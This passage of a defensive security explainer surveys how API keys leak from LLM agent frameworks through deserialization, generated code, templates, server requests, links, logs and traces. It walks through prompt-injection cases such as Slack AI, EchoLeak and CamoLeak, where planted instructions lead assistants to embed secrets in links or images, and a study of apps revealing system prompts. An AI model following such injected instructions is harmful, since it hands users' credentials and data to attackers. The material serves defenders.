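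### The msgpack flaw and an optional fix

CVE-2026-28277, from March 5, 2026, concerned msgpack itself. The loader rebuilt any type of Python object that the checkpoint described, which could lead to code execution. According to GitHub's *GHSA-G48C-2WQR-H844* (2026), an attacker had to be able to change the saved bytes, for example after breaking into the database, so sending the agent a malicious message was not enough.

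The fix in langgraph 1.0.10 was an allowlist that developers can turn on with the environment variable LANGGRAPH_STRICT_MSGPACK. In strict mode, the loader rebuilds only a small set of safe types, such as dates and decimal numbers, plus any that the developer permits. LangGraph can build most of this list from the data types that an agent declares. GitHub warns that some storage components do not support the automatic list, and that a developer's custom loading code can bypass the checks.

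Strict mode is off by default. Without it, the loader logs a warning about an unregistered type and then rebuilds the object anyway, according to LangChain's *allowed_msgpack_modules*. In *How to register type in langgraph*, sog reports this behavior in langgraph 1.1.4, which was released after the fix, and quotes a warning that the loader will block the type "in a future version". According to LangChain's *langgraph-checkpoint 4.3.2* (2026), the page for a release dated November 14, the serializer still allows any Python type by default, and new applications should restrict it.

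The settings are also easy to get wrong. The same developer tried to register the type through an environment variable that, according to a reply, does not exist, and the program ignored it. In *[Feature Request] Wire allowed_msgpack_modules in langgraph.json*, another user reports that the allowlist setting in LangGraph's configuration file had no effect in the development runtime, and that even an obviously invalid value produced no error. Both developers wanted to permit more types, so the failures only inconvenienced them. A developer who tried to restrict types in the same way could wrongly believe that the allowlist was working.

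OSV's *PYSEC-2026-83* lists a fixed version for this flaw, 1.0.10rc1, but its description states that no known patch is public. A team that reads only the description could put off an available upgrade.

### A second repair to the JSON loader

On June 16, 2026, the maintainers disclosed CVE-2026-48775, another flaw involving the JSON format. LangGraph had stopped relying on JSON for new checkpoints, but its loader could still read old JSON checkpoints. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2573* (2026) reports that altered JSON data could make the loader rebuild objects the application did not expect, and possibly run code. As with the March flaw, the attacker needed write access to the checkpoint store.

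Version 4.1.1 of langgraph-checkpoint limits the loader to calling a class's ordinary constructor with the saved arguments. This has a minor drawback for some checkpoints from before October 2025, which contain Pydantic objects that relied on being rebuilt without validation. The loader now returns these objects as plain dictionaries, so an agent that resumes from such a checkpoint may not work as before.

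OSV's *CVE-2026-48775* (2026) describes the affected product as "LangGraph SQLite Checkpoint", but the serializer is also the default for PostgreSQL. The update is therefore relevant to teams that use PostgreSQL too.

### How much the checkpoint flaws reveal about model output

The March and June flaws are weak evidence that model output can expose keys. Someone who can rewrite checkpoints has usually stolen a database password or broken into a server, which need not involve the model. The maintainers reported no evidence that either flaw had been exploited and knew of no practical way to exploit either in existing deployments. GitLab's *CVE-2026-48775* (2026) repeats their description of the June flaw as a "defense-in-depth issue", meaning the fix limits damage after another protection has failed.

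They still matter for protecting keys. The checkpoint database may contain no API keys while the process that loads the checkpoints holds several. Code execution lets an attacker with access to the database reach those keys.

An agent with a tool that can write to its own checkpoint database would be an exception, because injected text might then provide the write access these flaws require. Neither advisory describes such a case, and a developer can prevent it by giving the tool a separate database account that cannot change checkpoints.

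### Removing a trigger or enforcing a rule

A patch can remove an attack's trigger, the particular data or event that sets it off. Escaping the marker key and ending the fallback to JSON both do this. A patch can also restrict what the loader may create, regardless of where the data came from. Removing a trigger usually breaks less existing code, but it leaves the dangerous ability in place for anyone who finds another way to reach it.

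The November and December patches fixed the reported attacks and also introduced broader rules, but those rules did not apply everywhere. LangGraph's first allowlist covered JSON but not msgpack or the cache's pickle fallback. LangChain's new default did not apply to the older features that specified "all".

LangChain's prompt templates had the same kind of gap. According to CVELogic's *langchain langchain_core CVE Vulnerabilities*, one template class checked for attempts to read an object's internal attributes, but some others formatted templates without that check. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2563* lists 0.3.84 and 1.2.28 as the versions in which the maintainers fixed this flaw, CVE-2026-40087.

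If LangGraph turned on strict mode for everyone, some agents might fail to resume because their checkpoints contain unregistered types. For an existing application, that is a more likely problem than an attacker who can rewrite the database, so it makes sense to start with warnings. The argument is much weaker for new applications, which have no old checkpoints. LangGraph could make strict mode the default for them, but for now their developers choose whether to turn it on.

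### The record through 2026

The table gives the first disclosure date for each flaw. "Fixed in" refers to Python packages.

| Date | Flaw | Fixed in | Access the attacker needed | What remains after the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov. 5, 2025 | CVE-2025-64439, JSON checkpoints | langgraph-checkpoint 3.0.0 | Ability to get data saved in a checkpoint | The JSON loader needed another fix in June 2026 |
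| Dec. 23, 2025 | CVE-2025-68664, missing escape in LangChain | langchain-core 0.3.81 and 1.2.5 | Influence over data that LangChain saves and loads | Old features and the escaping needed another fix in May 2026 |
| Feb. 25, 2026 | CVE-2026-27794, cache fallback | langgraph-checkpoint 4.0.0 | Write access to the cache | The msgpack loader needed its own fix |
| Mar. 5, 2026 | CVE-2026-28277, msgpack checkpoints | langgraph 1.0.10 | Write access to the checkpoint store | The loader allows any Python type unless the developer restricts it |
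| May 8, 2026 | CVE-2026-44843, broad allowlist and escaping bypass | langchain-core 0.3.85 and 1.3.3 | Ability to submit structured data that LangChain keeps | "core" and "all" are still unsafe for untrusted data |
| June 16, 2026 | CVE-2026-48775, JSON checkpoints | langgraph-checkpoint 4.1.1 | Write access to the checkpoint store | Strict mode for msgpack is still optional |

The most recent LangChain advisory appears to be CVE-2026-55443, from June 22, 2026. It covers a different type of flaw, in which components could disclose files outside their intended folder. RedGem's *CVE-2026-55443* (2026) lists a model acting on untrusted input as one possible cause, and version 1.3.9 of the langchain package as a fix. OSV's entries for the May and June flaws are dated July 13, but the flaws are the same, so teams that have already installed the fixed versions do not need to patch again.

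## How can generated code, templates and links expose keys?

Generated code can expose keys when a framework runs it in a process that holds them. A template can expose them if its placeholders can read more than the text the developer meant to insert, and a link can if a browser or server opens an address that contains a key. None of these leaks depends on the object loader behind LangChain's serializer flaws, so patching that loader does not prevent them.

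In several of the cases below, the developer meant the model to supply only ordinary text, such as the name of a city, but another component treated that text as code or an address.

### LangChain's calculator

Early language models were poor at arithmetic, so LangChain included a component called LLMMathChain, which had the model translate a question into Python code, then ran the code and returned the result. According to NVIDIA's *Securing LLM Systems Against Prompt Injection*, the design assumed that a prompt about mathematics would lead the model to write only mathematics. NVIDIA's testers told the model to repeat a piece of code exactly, and the chain ran that code. They used text-davinci-003, an old OpenAI model, and expected other models to need slightly different wording.

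CVE-2023-29374, a code execution flaw in LangChain, exposed keys directly. Snyk's *Arbitrary Code Execution Affecting langchain package* (2023) demonstrates an attack that targets the OpenAI key in the process's environment. Because the chain returned the code's output, the user would receive the key in place of a math answer. An attacker who could not see the answer, such as the author of a planted support ticket, could instead try code that sends the key to another server. Code execution is worse than most flaws in this respect because the code can often send the key out itself.

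A user reported the problem on LangChain's public issue tracker on January 30, 2023. NVIDIA gives 0.0.141 as a fixed version, but Snyk lists it as still vulnerable and recommends 0.0.142.

LangChain's maintainers needed several attempts to find a safe way to do calculations. Wiz's *CVE-2023-29374*, an AI-generated summary, reports that they switched to numexpr, a library for evaluating numerical expressions. By September 2023, GitLab's *CVE-2023-39631* (2023) listed a way to run arbitrary code through numexpr's evaluate function, which LangChain addressed in version 0.0.308. The problem returned a year later in a component for symbolic mathematics. Safety's *LangChain Experimental Eval Injection vulnerability* (2024) explains that the component passed untrusted input to a SymPy function that uses eval(), which runs text as Python code. A developer who reads only LangChain's code would see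 a call to a mathematics library and could easily miss the use of eval().

### A city name that ran as code

A similar flaw appeared in 2026 in Semantic Kernel, Microsoft's open source framework for AI agents, although here the model was not supposed to write code. Microsoft (2026) demonstrates the flaw, CVE-2026-26030, with an agent that finds hotels. When a user asks for hotels in Paris, the model calls a search function with "Paris" as the city. To filter the list of hotels, the framework pasted the city name into a line of Python and ran the line with eval(). A "city name" with the right punctuation could end the quoted string early, and Python would treat the rest as code.

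Microsoft used a single prompt to launch the Windows calculator on the machine running the agent. Code run this way could also read environment variables. The attack required that the attacker could influence the agent's input and that the agent used the search plugin with Semantic Kernel's in-memory document store in its default configuration. GitLab's *CVE-2026-26030* (2026), dated February 19, lists version 1.39.4 of the Python package as the fix and, as a workaround, recommends avoiding the in-memory store in production.

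Before the patch, the framework checked that a filter was a single expression, searched it for a list of dangerous names, and removed Python's built-in functions before running it. The list was incomplete, and removing the built-in functions did little because code can reach the rest of the language through the type of almost any Python value. The patch relies mainly on allowlists. A filter may now contain only simple constructs such as comparisons, logic and arithmetic, may call only approved functions, and may refer by name only to the record it is checking.

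A simpler design for a search by city uses ordinary code to compare each record's city with the model's text. Because the text never becomes code, it doesn't need inspection. Semantic Kernel also accepts more complicated filters, which is probably why Microsoft restricted the expressions instead of removing them.

Lists of forbidden text have failed in other agents too. SC Media's *Shell injection flaw found in 10 of 11 open-source AI agents* (2026) reports that the security company Adversa AI bypassed the command filters of all but one of the agents it surveyed. The filters checked each command as text, but the Bash shell rewrote the command before running it, which could give an attacker access to SSH keys and cloud credentials. *A Package Name Was All It Took* (Smith, 2026) reports that researchers at BeyondTrust used another harmless-looking input, a package name, to reach an AI agent's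 AWS credentials.

### What an empty environment protects

Some applications have a good reason to run generated code, for example to analyze a customer's spreadsheet. Developers often run it in a separate process, but this alone does little to protect keys, because a new process normally inherits its parent's environment variables. If the shop's chatbot started a process this way, the generated code could read all four of the shop's secrets. To prevent this, the developer has to start the process with an empty environment, or with only the harmless variables it needs.

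Generated code then cannot look up a key by name. It also runs outside the main process's memory, so it cannot simply inspect a model object that contains a key. This would have stopped the demonstration in Snyk's record, which looked for the key in the environment of the process running the calculation.

Generated code that runs with an empty environment can still read files. If it runs under the same user account as the application, it can read the application's configuration files, including any that contain keys. On Linux, a process can often read the environment of another process under the same account through a special file, so the code might also recover the variables that the developer left out. Running the code under a separate account prevents both if the developer also sets the file permissions correctly. Running it in a container or virtual machine without the files is safer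 still.

Network access can also expose keys. Many cloud servers can obtain temporary credentials from an internal address, and any process on the machine may be able to request them unless the operator prevents it. Other programs on the same machine can also be targets. In a post about AutoGen Studio, a tool for building agents, Microsoft (2026) warns that if an agent browses untrusted pages and can reach privileged local services, those pages may be able to reach the services through the agent. Microsoft fixed this flaw in AutoGen Studio during development, and the affected feature was never in a release on PyPI, the main source of Python packages.

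However well the generated code is isolated, it needs a database credential if it has to query the order database itself, and an attacker who controls the code can use that credential.

### How files crossed a sandbox boundary

Semantic Kernel can run generated Python code in a sandbox, an isolated environment in Microsoft's cloud with its own file system. Helper functions on the host, the machine where the agent runs, copy files in and out. In the .NET version, Microsoft's developers had accidentally marked the download helper as a tool, so the model could call it and choose where on the host to save a file. Microsoft found that, because of this flaw (CVE-2026-25592), an injected prompt could make the model create a script in the sandbox and save it to the host's Startup folder, where Windows would run it at the next sign-in.

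Copying files in the other direction, from the host into the sandbox, threatened keys more directly. The upload helper in both the Python and .NET versions accepted any file path on the host. An injected prompt could make it copy SSH keys or other credentials into the sandbox, where attacker-influenced code could read them. Giving the sandbox an empty environment would not have prevented this, because a trusted component outside the sandbox did the copying.

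Version 1.71.0 of the .NET package removes the marking, so the model can no longer call the download helper. It also checks file paths when a developer's own code calls the function. Developers have to turn on similar protections for uploads, so upgrading alone may not restrict uploads. Microsoft's instructions for checking exposure mention only the .NET version, so a Python team that follows them could overlook the upload problem. OSV's *Semantic Kernel has Arbitrary File Write via AI Agent Function Calling* rates the flaw 9.9 and suggests a filter on function arguments for teams that cannot upgrade.

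Software that handles the sandbox's results needs the same scrutiny. In *Top AI coding agents can be easy victims to sandbox escapes*, Fadilpašić (2026) gives the example of a host component that reads a coding agent's output from outside the sandbox.

### Placeholders that read attributes

The shop might use the prompt template "Answer this question from {customer}". Simple substitution would replace the placeholder with the customer's name, and the result would be only text, whatever the name contains. Many template formats allow more. In Python's formatting style, {customer.email} reads the "email" attribute of a customer object, and square brackets look up an entry in a dictionary. Jinja2 adds conditions, loops and access to an object's methods.

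Reading attributes can be dangerous because Python objects have many that their authors never meant to display. A Python function, for instance, keeps a reference to the global variables of the module that defined it. Those may include the standard module for reading environment variables. A template that can follow attributes and look up dictionary entries may therefore get from a chat message to an API key without calling a function.

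LangChain's templates had this problem, which the maintainers disclosed as CVE-2025-65106. GitLab's *CVE-2025-65106* (2025) dates the disclosure to November 20, a month before the serializer advisory, and lists 0.3.80 and 1.0.7 as the fixed versions of langchain-core. The full advisory, which OSV's *LangChain Vulnerable to Template Injection via Attribute Access in Prompt Templates* (2026) reproduces, covers three formats:

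| Format | What a placeholder could read before the patch | What it could read after the patch |
|---|---|---|
| f-string (Python's formatting style) | Attributes and dictionary entries | Only the variable itself |
| Mustache | Attributes of any object | Entries in dictionaries, lists and tuples |
| Jinja2 | Attributes and methods, except those whose names begin and end with double underscores | Only the variable itself, until version 1.1.3 |

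In version 1.1.3, the maintainers restored Jinja2's old behavior because the restriction had broken existing templates. They consider Jinja2 suitable only for templates from trusted sources and doubt that anyone can fully confine it.

The maintainers describe the f-string format as the clear vulnerability and the other two changes as precautions, but their examples make that ranking less clear. The f-string example works only if the calling program also supplies a variable named after the whole attribute expression, which few programs would do unless they fill in a template's variables automatically. The Mustache example doesn't need such a variable, so a team that accepts templates from users should treat the Mustache change as more than a precaution.

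DictPromptTemplate and ImagePromptTemplate were among the template classes that lacked the f-string check until the fix for CVE-2026-40087, according to OSV's *LangChain has incomplete f-string validation in prompt templates* (2026). That flaw scores 5.3, compared with GitLab's 8.2 for the original flaw, mainly because it is rated as letting an attacker read less.

### When model output becomes a template

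All of this requires an attacker to control the template itself, not just a value inserted into it. If the shop's template is fixed and the model's reply fills a placeholder, LangChain inserts any braces in the reply as ordinary characters. Even an attacker who controls the template finds little if all the variables are plain strings, as they usually are. Message objects, which LangChain's MessagesPlaceholder passes to templates, give the attacker more to explore.

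An application could still give the model this control. Some programs ask a model to write or improve a prompt, then use the result as a template. A developer could also do it accidentally by adding an old support ticket or an earlier reply to the template before LangChain fills it in. The stolen value would then be part of the next prompt, and the model could repeat it in its answer. Passing that text as a variable avoids the problem. For many chatbots, the maintainers suggest building message objects directly instead of using templates.

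CVE-2026-34070, a flaw in how LangChain loads prompts from files, is harder to reach through model output. A prompt configuration can refer to other files, and two older functions, load_prompt() and load_prompt_from_config(), did not check where those files were. GitLab's *CVE-2026-34070* (2026) describes an attacker who influences a configuration that the application passes to these functions. A model's response could reach the flaw only if the application turned it into such a configuration. A tool for designing agents might do this, but the shop's chatbot has no reason to.

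The functions also accepted only .txt files for templates and JSON or YAML files for examples. These checks should block the ".env" files where many developers keep keys, but a YAML configuration file might pass. The flaw is therefore a realistic risk for services that let users upload prompt configurations, but is unlikely to affect most applications that only process model output.

Version 1.2.22 of langchain-core rejects absolute paths and paths that lead outside a folder, unless the developer sets `allow_dangerous_paths`. According to Corgea's *LangChain Core has Path Traversal vulnerabilites in legacy `load_prompt` functions*, the maintainers also deprecated the functions and recommend `dumps()`, `loads()` and their dictionary equivalents instead. Those replacements are fine for a team's own prompts, but with the loader's default allowlist they are unsafe for configurations from strangers.

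### Addresses that the server opens

A web server receives the path and parameters of every URL requested from it. If a model writes a URL on an attacker's domain with a key at the end, the attacker can read the key in the server's logs once any machine opens the URL.

LangChain's APIChain gave the model documentation for an outside service, let it write the request, and sent that request from the application's own server. NVIDIA's testers got the model to name a different address, and the chain fetched it and returned the contents. This server-side request forgery vulnerability is CVE-2023-32786. Such requests can reach internal services that are closed to the public, and they could include any API key that the application attaches.

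LangChain moved the affected chains out of its core library. NVIDIA recommends strict parameters for outside calls. For the shop, this would mean that the developer's code sets the address of the order system and the model supplies only an order number. The code can then check the number without having to judge an address.

Some programs have to follow addresses they cannot know in advance. According to Unit 42, the research group of security company Palo Alto Networks, LangChain fixed another request forgery flaw, CVE-2023-46229, with a user-controlled list of permitted domains. Checks like this are hard to get right. Ecosyste.ms' *Security Advisories for langchain in pypi* lists a low-severity bypass of the protection in LangChain's image token counting. It uses DNS rebinding, in which a domain name points to a permitted machine during the check and to a different one during the request.

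Requests from a server can also be harder for the victim to notice. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, a 2025 flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when connected to Gmail. The service's own servers sent the request, so a company that monitored its employees' browsers and computers might not have detected it.

### The Slack AI link

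Keys that leak through links and images usually come from material the model reads, and the process's environment may not be involved. In August 2024, the security company PromptArmor showed this with Slack AI, which answers questions about a workplace's Slack messages.

In PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection*, a developer stores an API key in a private channel. An attacker with an account in the same workspace posts instructions in a public channel that has no other members. When the developer later asks Slack AI for the key, the search retrieves both messages. The model follows the instructions and answers with an error message and a link to log in again. The link's URL contains the key, so clicking the link sends the key to the attacker.

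The victim had to click the link but had little reason to be suspicious. The answer cited only the developer's private channel, and the attacker's message did not appear on the first page of search results. The attacker also didn't need to know the key or where the developer had put it.

PromptArmor reported the flaw on August 14. Five days later, Slack replied that the evidence was insufficient and that members are meant to be able to search public channels. This was true but didn't address the leak, since the key was in a private channel. Slack (2024) released a patch on August 20, the day the finding became public, and reported no evidence of unauthorized access to customer data. It described the problem as phishing under "very limited and specific circumstances".

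### Link filters and content security policies

In chat applications that display Markdown, a simple formatting language, an attacker can use an image instead of a link, because the browser fetches images without a click. Willison's *GitHub Copilot Chat* lists ChatGPT, Google Bard and Amazon Q among the products that had this flaw. GitHub fixed it in its coding assistant by disabling images from untrusted domains.

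An application can restrict addresses in the response itself or in the browser. A link filter removes or disables links before the answer is displayed. It is effective only if it recognizes every form of link that the display software accepts.

A content security policy is a set of rules that a website sends to the browser, including which domains a page may load images and scripts from. The browser enforces these rules, so it can block an image that the filter missed. The policy generally does not control which links a user can follow, so it would not have stopped the Slack AI attack. Amazon fixed a similar problem in Amazon Q for Business by no longer displaying links, according to *Trust No AI* (2024).

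### How allowed domains defeated the policies

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that Aim Security disclosed in June 2025, let an attacker bypass both kinds of restriction. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack from public reports. An attacker sent an employee an email with instructions that read like an ordinary business request. When the employee later asked a question, Copilot retrieved the email, followed the instructions and put internal information into the address of an image. Copilot's link filter recognized the usual Markdown form of a link but missed an alternative one.

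The image got past the content security policy through a Microsoft Teams service that fetches other addresses on request. The attacker's domain was not on the policy's list of allowed domains, but the Teams service was. The browser contacted Teams, which passed the request on to the attacker's server. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers before the disclosure.

The CamoLeak attack defeated a more careful design in GitHub Copilot Chat. GitHub's policy blocked images from outside domains, so GitHub displayed them through its own proxy, Camo. Each Camo address has a cryptographic signature that only GitHub can create, which stops an attacker from adding stolen data to the address. Legit Security's *CamoLeak* explains that the company's researcher obtained a valid signed address in advance for each letter and symbol. Hidden instructions in a pull request (a proposed code change) then made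 Copilot display tiny images from these addresses in an order that spelled out the stolen text. The attacker could read the text from the order in which the image requests arrived.

CamoLeak involved credentials as well as source code. The researcher had Copilot search a victim's code for an AWS key and send out the result. The Slack AI demonstration also stole an API key. The published EchoLeak attack targeted an organization's internal data in general, not credentials specifically, though that data could include a password in an email.

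Reddy and Gujral recommend a strict policy that permits only the application's own domains. This may not be enough, because in EchoLeak the domain that relayed the data belonged to Microsoft. A team that writes a policy should therefore check what each permitted domain can be made to fetch, as well as who owns it. Reddy and Gujral also expect a signed image proxy to block such leaks, but data leaked through GitHub's Camo, which was a signed proxy. Their ratings of defenses are theoretical, because they ran no experiments. GitHub eventually chose a simpler fix and had turned off images in Copilot Chat completely by August 14, 2025.

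### Where each route can be closed

The fixes below remove the extra meaning from the model's text, so they do not depend on recognizing an attack.

| Mechanism | Where the key has to be | Channel out | Structural fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated code or expressions | In the environment, memory or files that the code can reach | The computed answer, or a request made by the code | Treat model output as a value; if the application must run generated code, do so where there are no keys |
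| Template evaluation | Within reach of an object passed to the template | The filled-in prompt, then the model's reply | Keep the template fixed and insert untrusted text only as plain values |
| Server-side request | Attached to the request, in the model's context, or on an internal service | The request itself, or the contents it returns | Fix the address in code and let the model supply only checked parameters |
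| Displayed link or image | In messages, documents or code that the model can read | A click, or an automatic image request, sometimes through an allowed domain | Show model-written addresses as plain text and do not load images from them |

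## How do logs, traces and tool results expose keys?

Logs, traces and tool results expose keys by copying them to places that more people can read. A developer prints a token while looking for a bug, or an error message includes the request that failed, and the framework saves the text like any other. Fixes for generated code, templates and links do not help, because the key leaks even when every component handles the text as plain text. Often there is no attack. A colleague may see the key while checking a trace, or a customer may see it after asking an ordinary question.

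Perhaps two people at the shop know the order system's password, but everyone who works on the chatbot can open its traces. LangSmith's Python client fetches the inputs, outputs, errors and events of each run by default, and its share_run() function creates a public link to a run. Both features are useful for debugging, but they also let a password in a trace reach many more people than one in an environment variable.

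### The copy that LangSmith did not redact

The LangSmith SDK sends an application's traces to LangSmith. Developers who do not want to store model responses there can use a setting called hide_outputs in Python and hideOutputs in JavaScript. It removes a run's outputs before upload or passes them through the developer's own filter. Until April 2026, the setting did not remove or filter a second copy of each streamed response.

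The SDK records each piece of a streamed response as an event. According to LangChain's *Event*, an event has a name, a time and a payload whose form varies. In a "new_token" event, the payload contains the text. (A token here is a short piece of text, not a credential.) NVD's *CVE-2026-41182 Detail* explains that the redaction code processed a run's inputs and outputs but not its events. In an older version of LangSmith's source code, the update_run() function passes the outputs through the redaction function and then, a few lines later, copies the events into the upload unchanged.

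Suppose the model's answer contains the fake key "sk-fake-98765" and the developer has chosen to hide all outputs. In simplified form, LangSmith would receive this:

```
{"outputs": {},
 "events": [
   {"name": "new_token", "kwargs": {"token": "Your key is sk-fa"}},
   {"name": "new_token", "kwargs": {"token": "ke-987"}},
   {"name": "new_token", "kwargs": {"token": "65"}}]}
```

The outputs field is empty, as the developer wanted, so a test that checked only that field would pass. But anyone who joins the three tokens gets the whole answer, including the key.

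Versions 0.7.31 of the Python SDK and 0.5.19 of the JavaScript SDK fix the flaw. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2583* (2026) lists every earlier Python release as affected and rates the flaw 5.3 (medium). The score is calculated for an attacker without an account, although reading a trace normally requires access to the LangSmith workspace or a shared link. Upgrading changes what the SDK sends but does not clean traces that a team has already uploaded.

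This flaw could expose a key only if the model's response already contained the key. The key might have come from a retrieved document, the system prompt or a tool result.

### From a print statement to the chat

An agent skill is a package of instructions and scripts that a user installs to give an AI agent a new ability, such as managing a calendar. *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes how, when an agent runs one of these scripts, the host program captures everything the script prints, including error messages, and inserts it into the model's context, which is the text the model reads before it responds.

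Programmers print values all the time to see what their code is doing. On a programmer's own computer, the output appears in a terminal window and does little harm. When an agent runs the same code, a printed key can spread in several steps:

1. The script prints the key, and the host program adds the output to the model's context.
2. The model may repeat the key in its answer, either because a user asks about the output or because injected text tells it to.
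3. If the application saves the conversation, the key goes into the chat history, and the model reads it again in later turns.
4. If tracing is on, the trace may store the key as part of the tool's result, and again in the next prompt and the answer.

Deleting the print statement prevents new copies but leaves all the old ones in place.

A Google Workspace skill printed two OAuth tokens, which are credentials that let a program act on a user's account. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that someone could get the tokens by asking the agent to show them. The researchers confirmed the leak in a sandbox with an indirect prompt injection.

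With a LangChain tool such as the shop's order lookup, the model receives what the function returns, while anything the function prints goes to the server's log. But if the database connection fails and the function returns the raw error message, the model could receive the database address and password in that message.

### How many agent skills leak credentials

In April 2026, Chen and colleagues published their study of 17,022 skills, randomly sampled from the 170,226 on SkillsMP, a public marketplace. They searched the skills' code and instructions for signs of credential handling and found 3,156 candidates, which they ran with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in isolated containers. Each container had mock keys in its environment variables and configuration files. Each key had a unique marker so that the researchers could trace a leak to its source.

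Researchers ran each skill three times with an ordinary request and three times with malicious instructions in the content it processed. Three of them then reviewed the 1,427 skills that behaved suspiciously and confirmed that 520 leaked credentials. They judged that 437 of these leaked by accident and 83 were malicious.

The study's percentages are easy to misread because they have different denominators:

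| Figure | What it counts | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1% | 520 skills that leaked credentials | All 17,022 sampled skills |
| 80.5% | 352 skills that exposed credentials in logs, debug output or API responses | The 437 skills with accidental leaks |
| 73.5% | 1,007 separate problems of that kind | The 1,371 problems in those 437 skills |

The 80.5% is a share of the skills that leak credentials by accident, not of all skills. The same 352 skills make up about 2% of the sample. When a skill does leak credentials by accident, the usual cause is output that its developer did not expect anyone else to read.

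Chen and colleagues also state that 466 of the 520 skills leaked credentials during normal execution. This is hard to reconcile with their classification, in which 237 of the accidental cases leaked in at most one of the three ordinary runs and leaked credentials mainly when they processed malicious content. The other 200 accidental cases, a little over 1% of the sample, leaked in at least two ordinary runs. For leaks that need no attacker, 200 is a better count than 466.

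Li and colleagues found an even lower rate in November 2026. They scanned all 48,682 skills on ClawHub, another registry, for code that might print a credential. Their scanner flagged 2,511 skills, of which 433 had evidence of a credential near the print statement. They read the code of those 433 and found that only 22 printed a real secret. From a sample of the other flagged skills, they estimated that about 125 more did, for a total of roughly 0.3% of the registry.

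Chen and colleagues' rate for exposed output is about seven times Li and colleagues' rate, but the two studies used different registries and methods. Li and colleagues read code and counted only real secret values that reached the output, whereas running a skill can also reveal secrets that appear only while it runs. Both studies may therefore be roughly right about what they measured. Neither covers private applications like the shop's, whose developers may be more careful than the average author of a free skill, or may have nobody checking their work.

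### Keys in system prompts

A system prompt contains the developer's standing instructions to the model, and the framework sends it with every request. If a developer puts a key there, the model receives the key, and a user may be able to get it by asking the model.

In *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (June 2026), Yang, Zeng and colleagues tested how often this works on 200 applications from each of six platforms, including OpenAI's GPT Store, Quora's Poe and ByteDance's Coze. They sent each application a set of known prompt-stealing questions and repeated every question ten times. Because a model can invent a plausible prompt, they asked developers to confirm the results where possible. Otherwise, they required consistent text in at least seven of the ten replies and agreement between two reviewers.

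Of the 1,200 applications, 1,064 revealed their system prompts. About 52% of those did so despite instructions not to.

Only 1.6% of the applications that leaked, or about 17, had what the researchers call access secrets in their prompts. This category includes private API addresses and system identifiers as well as API keys, so the number with usable keys may be smaller. One was a popular travel-planning application whose developer had put a key for the map service Amap in the prompt so that the model could request routes. Anyone who extracted the prompt could use the key at the developer's expense. The application could have added the key in its own code when it called Amap, without including it in the prompt.

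The 1.6% figure covers only keys in the prompt. An application with no keys in its system prompt could still leak them through its tools, so this figure and the ones for agent skills measure different habits and cannot be added together to get an overall rate.

### LiteLLM's errors and logs

LiteLLM is an open source library and proxy server that gives applications a single way to call many model providers. The proxy needs keys for all the providers it calls, so careless logging can expose keys for several of them.

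Its developers tried to mask keys in the log, but GitLab's *CVE-2024-9606* (2025) records that the masking code hid only the first five characters. The fake key from the LangSmith example would have become "\*\*\*\*\*ke-98765". Three of the hidden characters are "sk-", a common prefix that an attacker could guess, so the mask would have hidden only two characters of real information. The log would have looked redacted at a glance. Version 1.44.12 fixed the flaw.

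LiteLLM 1.52.1 could also leak the keys for Langfuse, a tracing service, when an error occurred while reading a team's settings. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-0330* (2025), these keys could give full access to the Langfuse project that stored all of the requests. Someone who obtained them could read every prompt and response in the project, including any other keys that users or tools had put there.

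The LiteLLM proxy's health check, which reports whether the connected models are working, leaked keys at least twice. Zero Day Initiative's *LiteLLM Information health API_KEY Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025) describes a flaw that let a logged-in user obtain stored credentials. Two researchers at Trend Micro reported it in March 2025, and LiteLLM fixed it in version 1.63.14. In January 2026, Snyk's *Information Exposure Affecting litellm package, versions [,1.80.11)* (2026) reported that a failed health check could return the original request headers, including the API key, in its error message. LiteLLM fixed this flaw in version 1.80.11. It is harder to exploit than the first because, according to Snyk, an attacker would need access to the network traffic.

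A month later, the proxy turned out to show expired session keys in other users' login errors. Snyk's *Insertion of Sensitive Information into Log File Affecting litellm package, versions [,1.80.15)* (2026) notes that an exposed key works only if an administrator's account reactivates the session, so this leak was the least serious of the group.

Error messages are a common place for such mistakes because developers write them for debugging, and the full request is often the most helpful thing to include. Error paths also run less often than the rest of a program, so a leak there can go unnoticed for a long time.

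The damage depends mostly on what the leaked credential can do. NHIMG's *CrewAI GitHub Token Leak Exposes Sensitive Source Code* describes a September 2025 leak at CrewAI, which makes an agent framework. An error on the company's platform showed users an internal GitHub token with administrator access to all of CrewAI's code repositories. CrewAI revoked the token and fixed the error handling within hours of hearing from the researchers at Noma Labs.

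### How redaction recognizes a key

Redaction software can remove a whole field, as hide_outputs does, or search the text for anything that looks like a secret. Removing the field is more reliable but makes the trace much less useful, since developers will struggle to find out why the chatbot gave a bad answer if they can't see the answer. Many teams will therefore prefer to search for secrets.

LangChain supplies search patterns for finding secrets in traces. Its *redact secrets* describes some patterns that match the known prefixes of particular companies' keys and others that match a sensitive name with a value assigned to it, such as "api_token=" followed by a string. The SDK replaces each match with "[SECRET_DETECTED]" before uploading the trace.

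These patterns can miss a key that the model streamed in pieces. In the earlier example, the first token ends with "sk-fa", which is too short to look like a key, and the other two tokens do not contain the prefix. A filter has to join the pieces before it searches them. This is easy for a trace, which the application can upload after the response is complete. It is harder for a chat window, because the filter would have to hold back some text until it could rule out a key, and the answer would appear less smoothly.

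Encoding a key also hides it from pattern matching. In Base64, a common way of writing data as plain letters and digits, "sk-fake-98765" becomes "c2stZmFrZS05ODc2NQ==". The prefix is gone, but anyone can decode the string in a second. Chen and colleagues found a skill whose developer had stored a client secret in the source code as Base64. A filter could decode anything that resembles Base64 and search the result, but there are many other encodings, and a model following injected instructions could put a space between the key's characters.

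Some secrets have no recognizable form. The shop's order system password might be a random string or the name of someone's dog. LangChain acknowledges that its patterns will miss a random string with no surrounding context. Developers can add patterns for their own keys or, in Python, put a known secret in a wrapper that marks it for redaction, but both require them to know in advance which secrets might appear.

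### The parts of a trace that a filter skips

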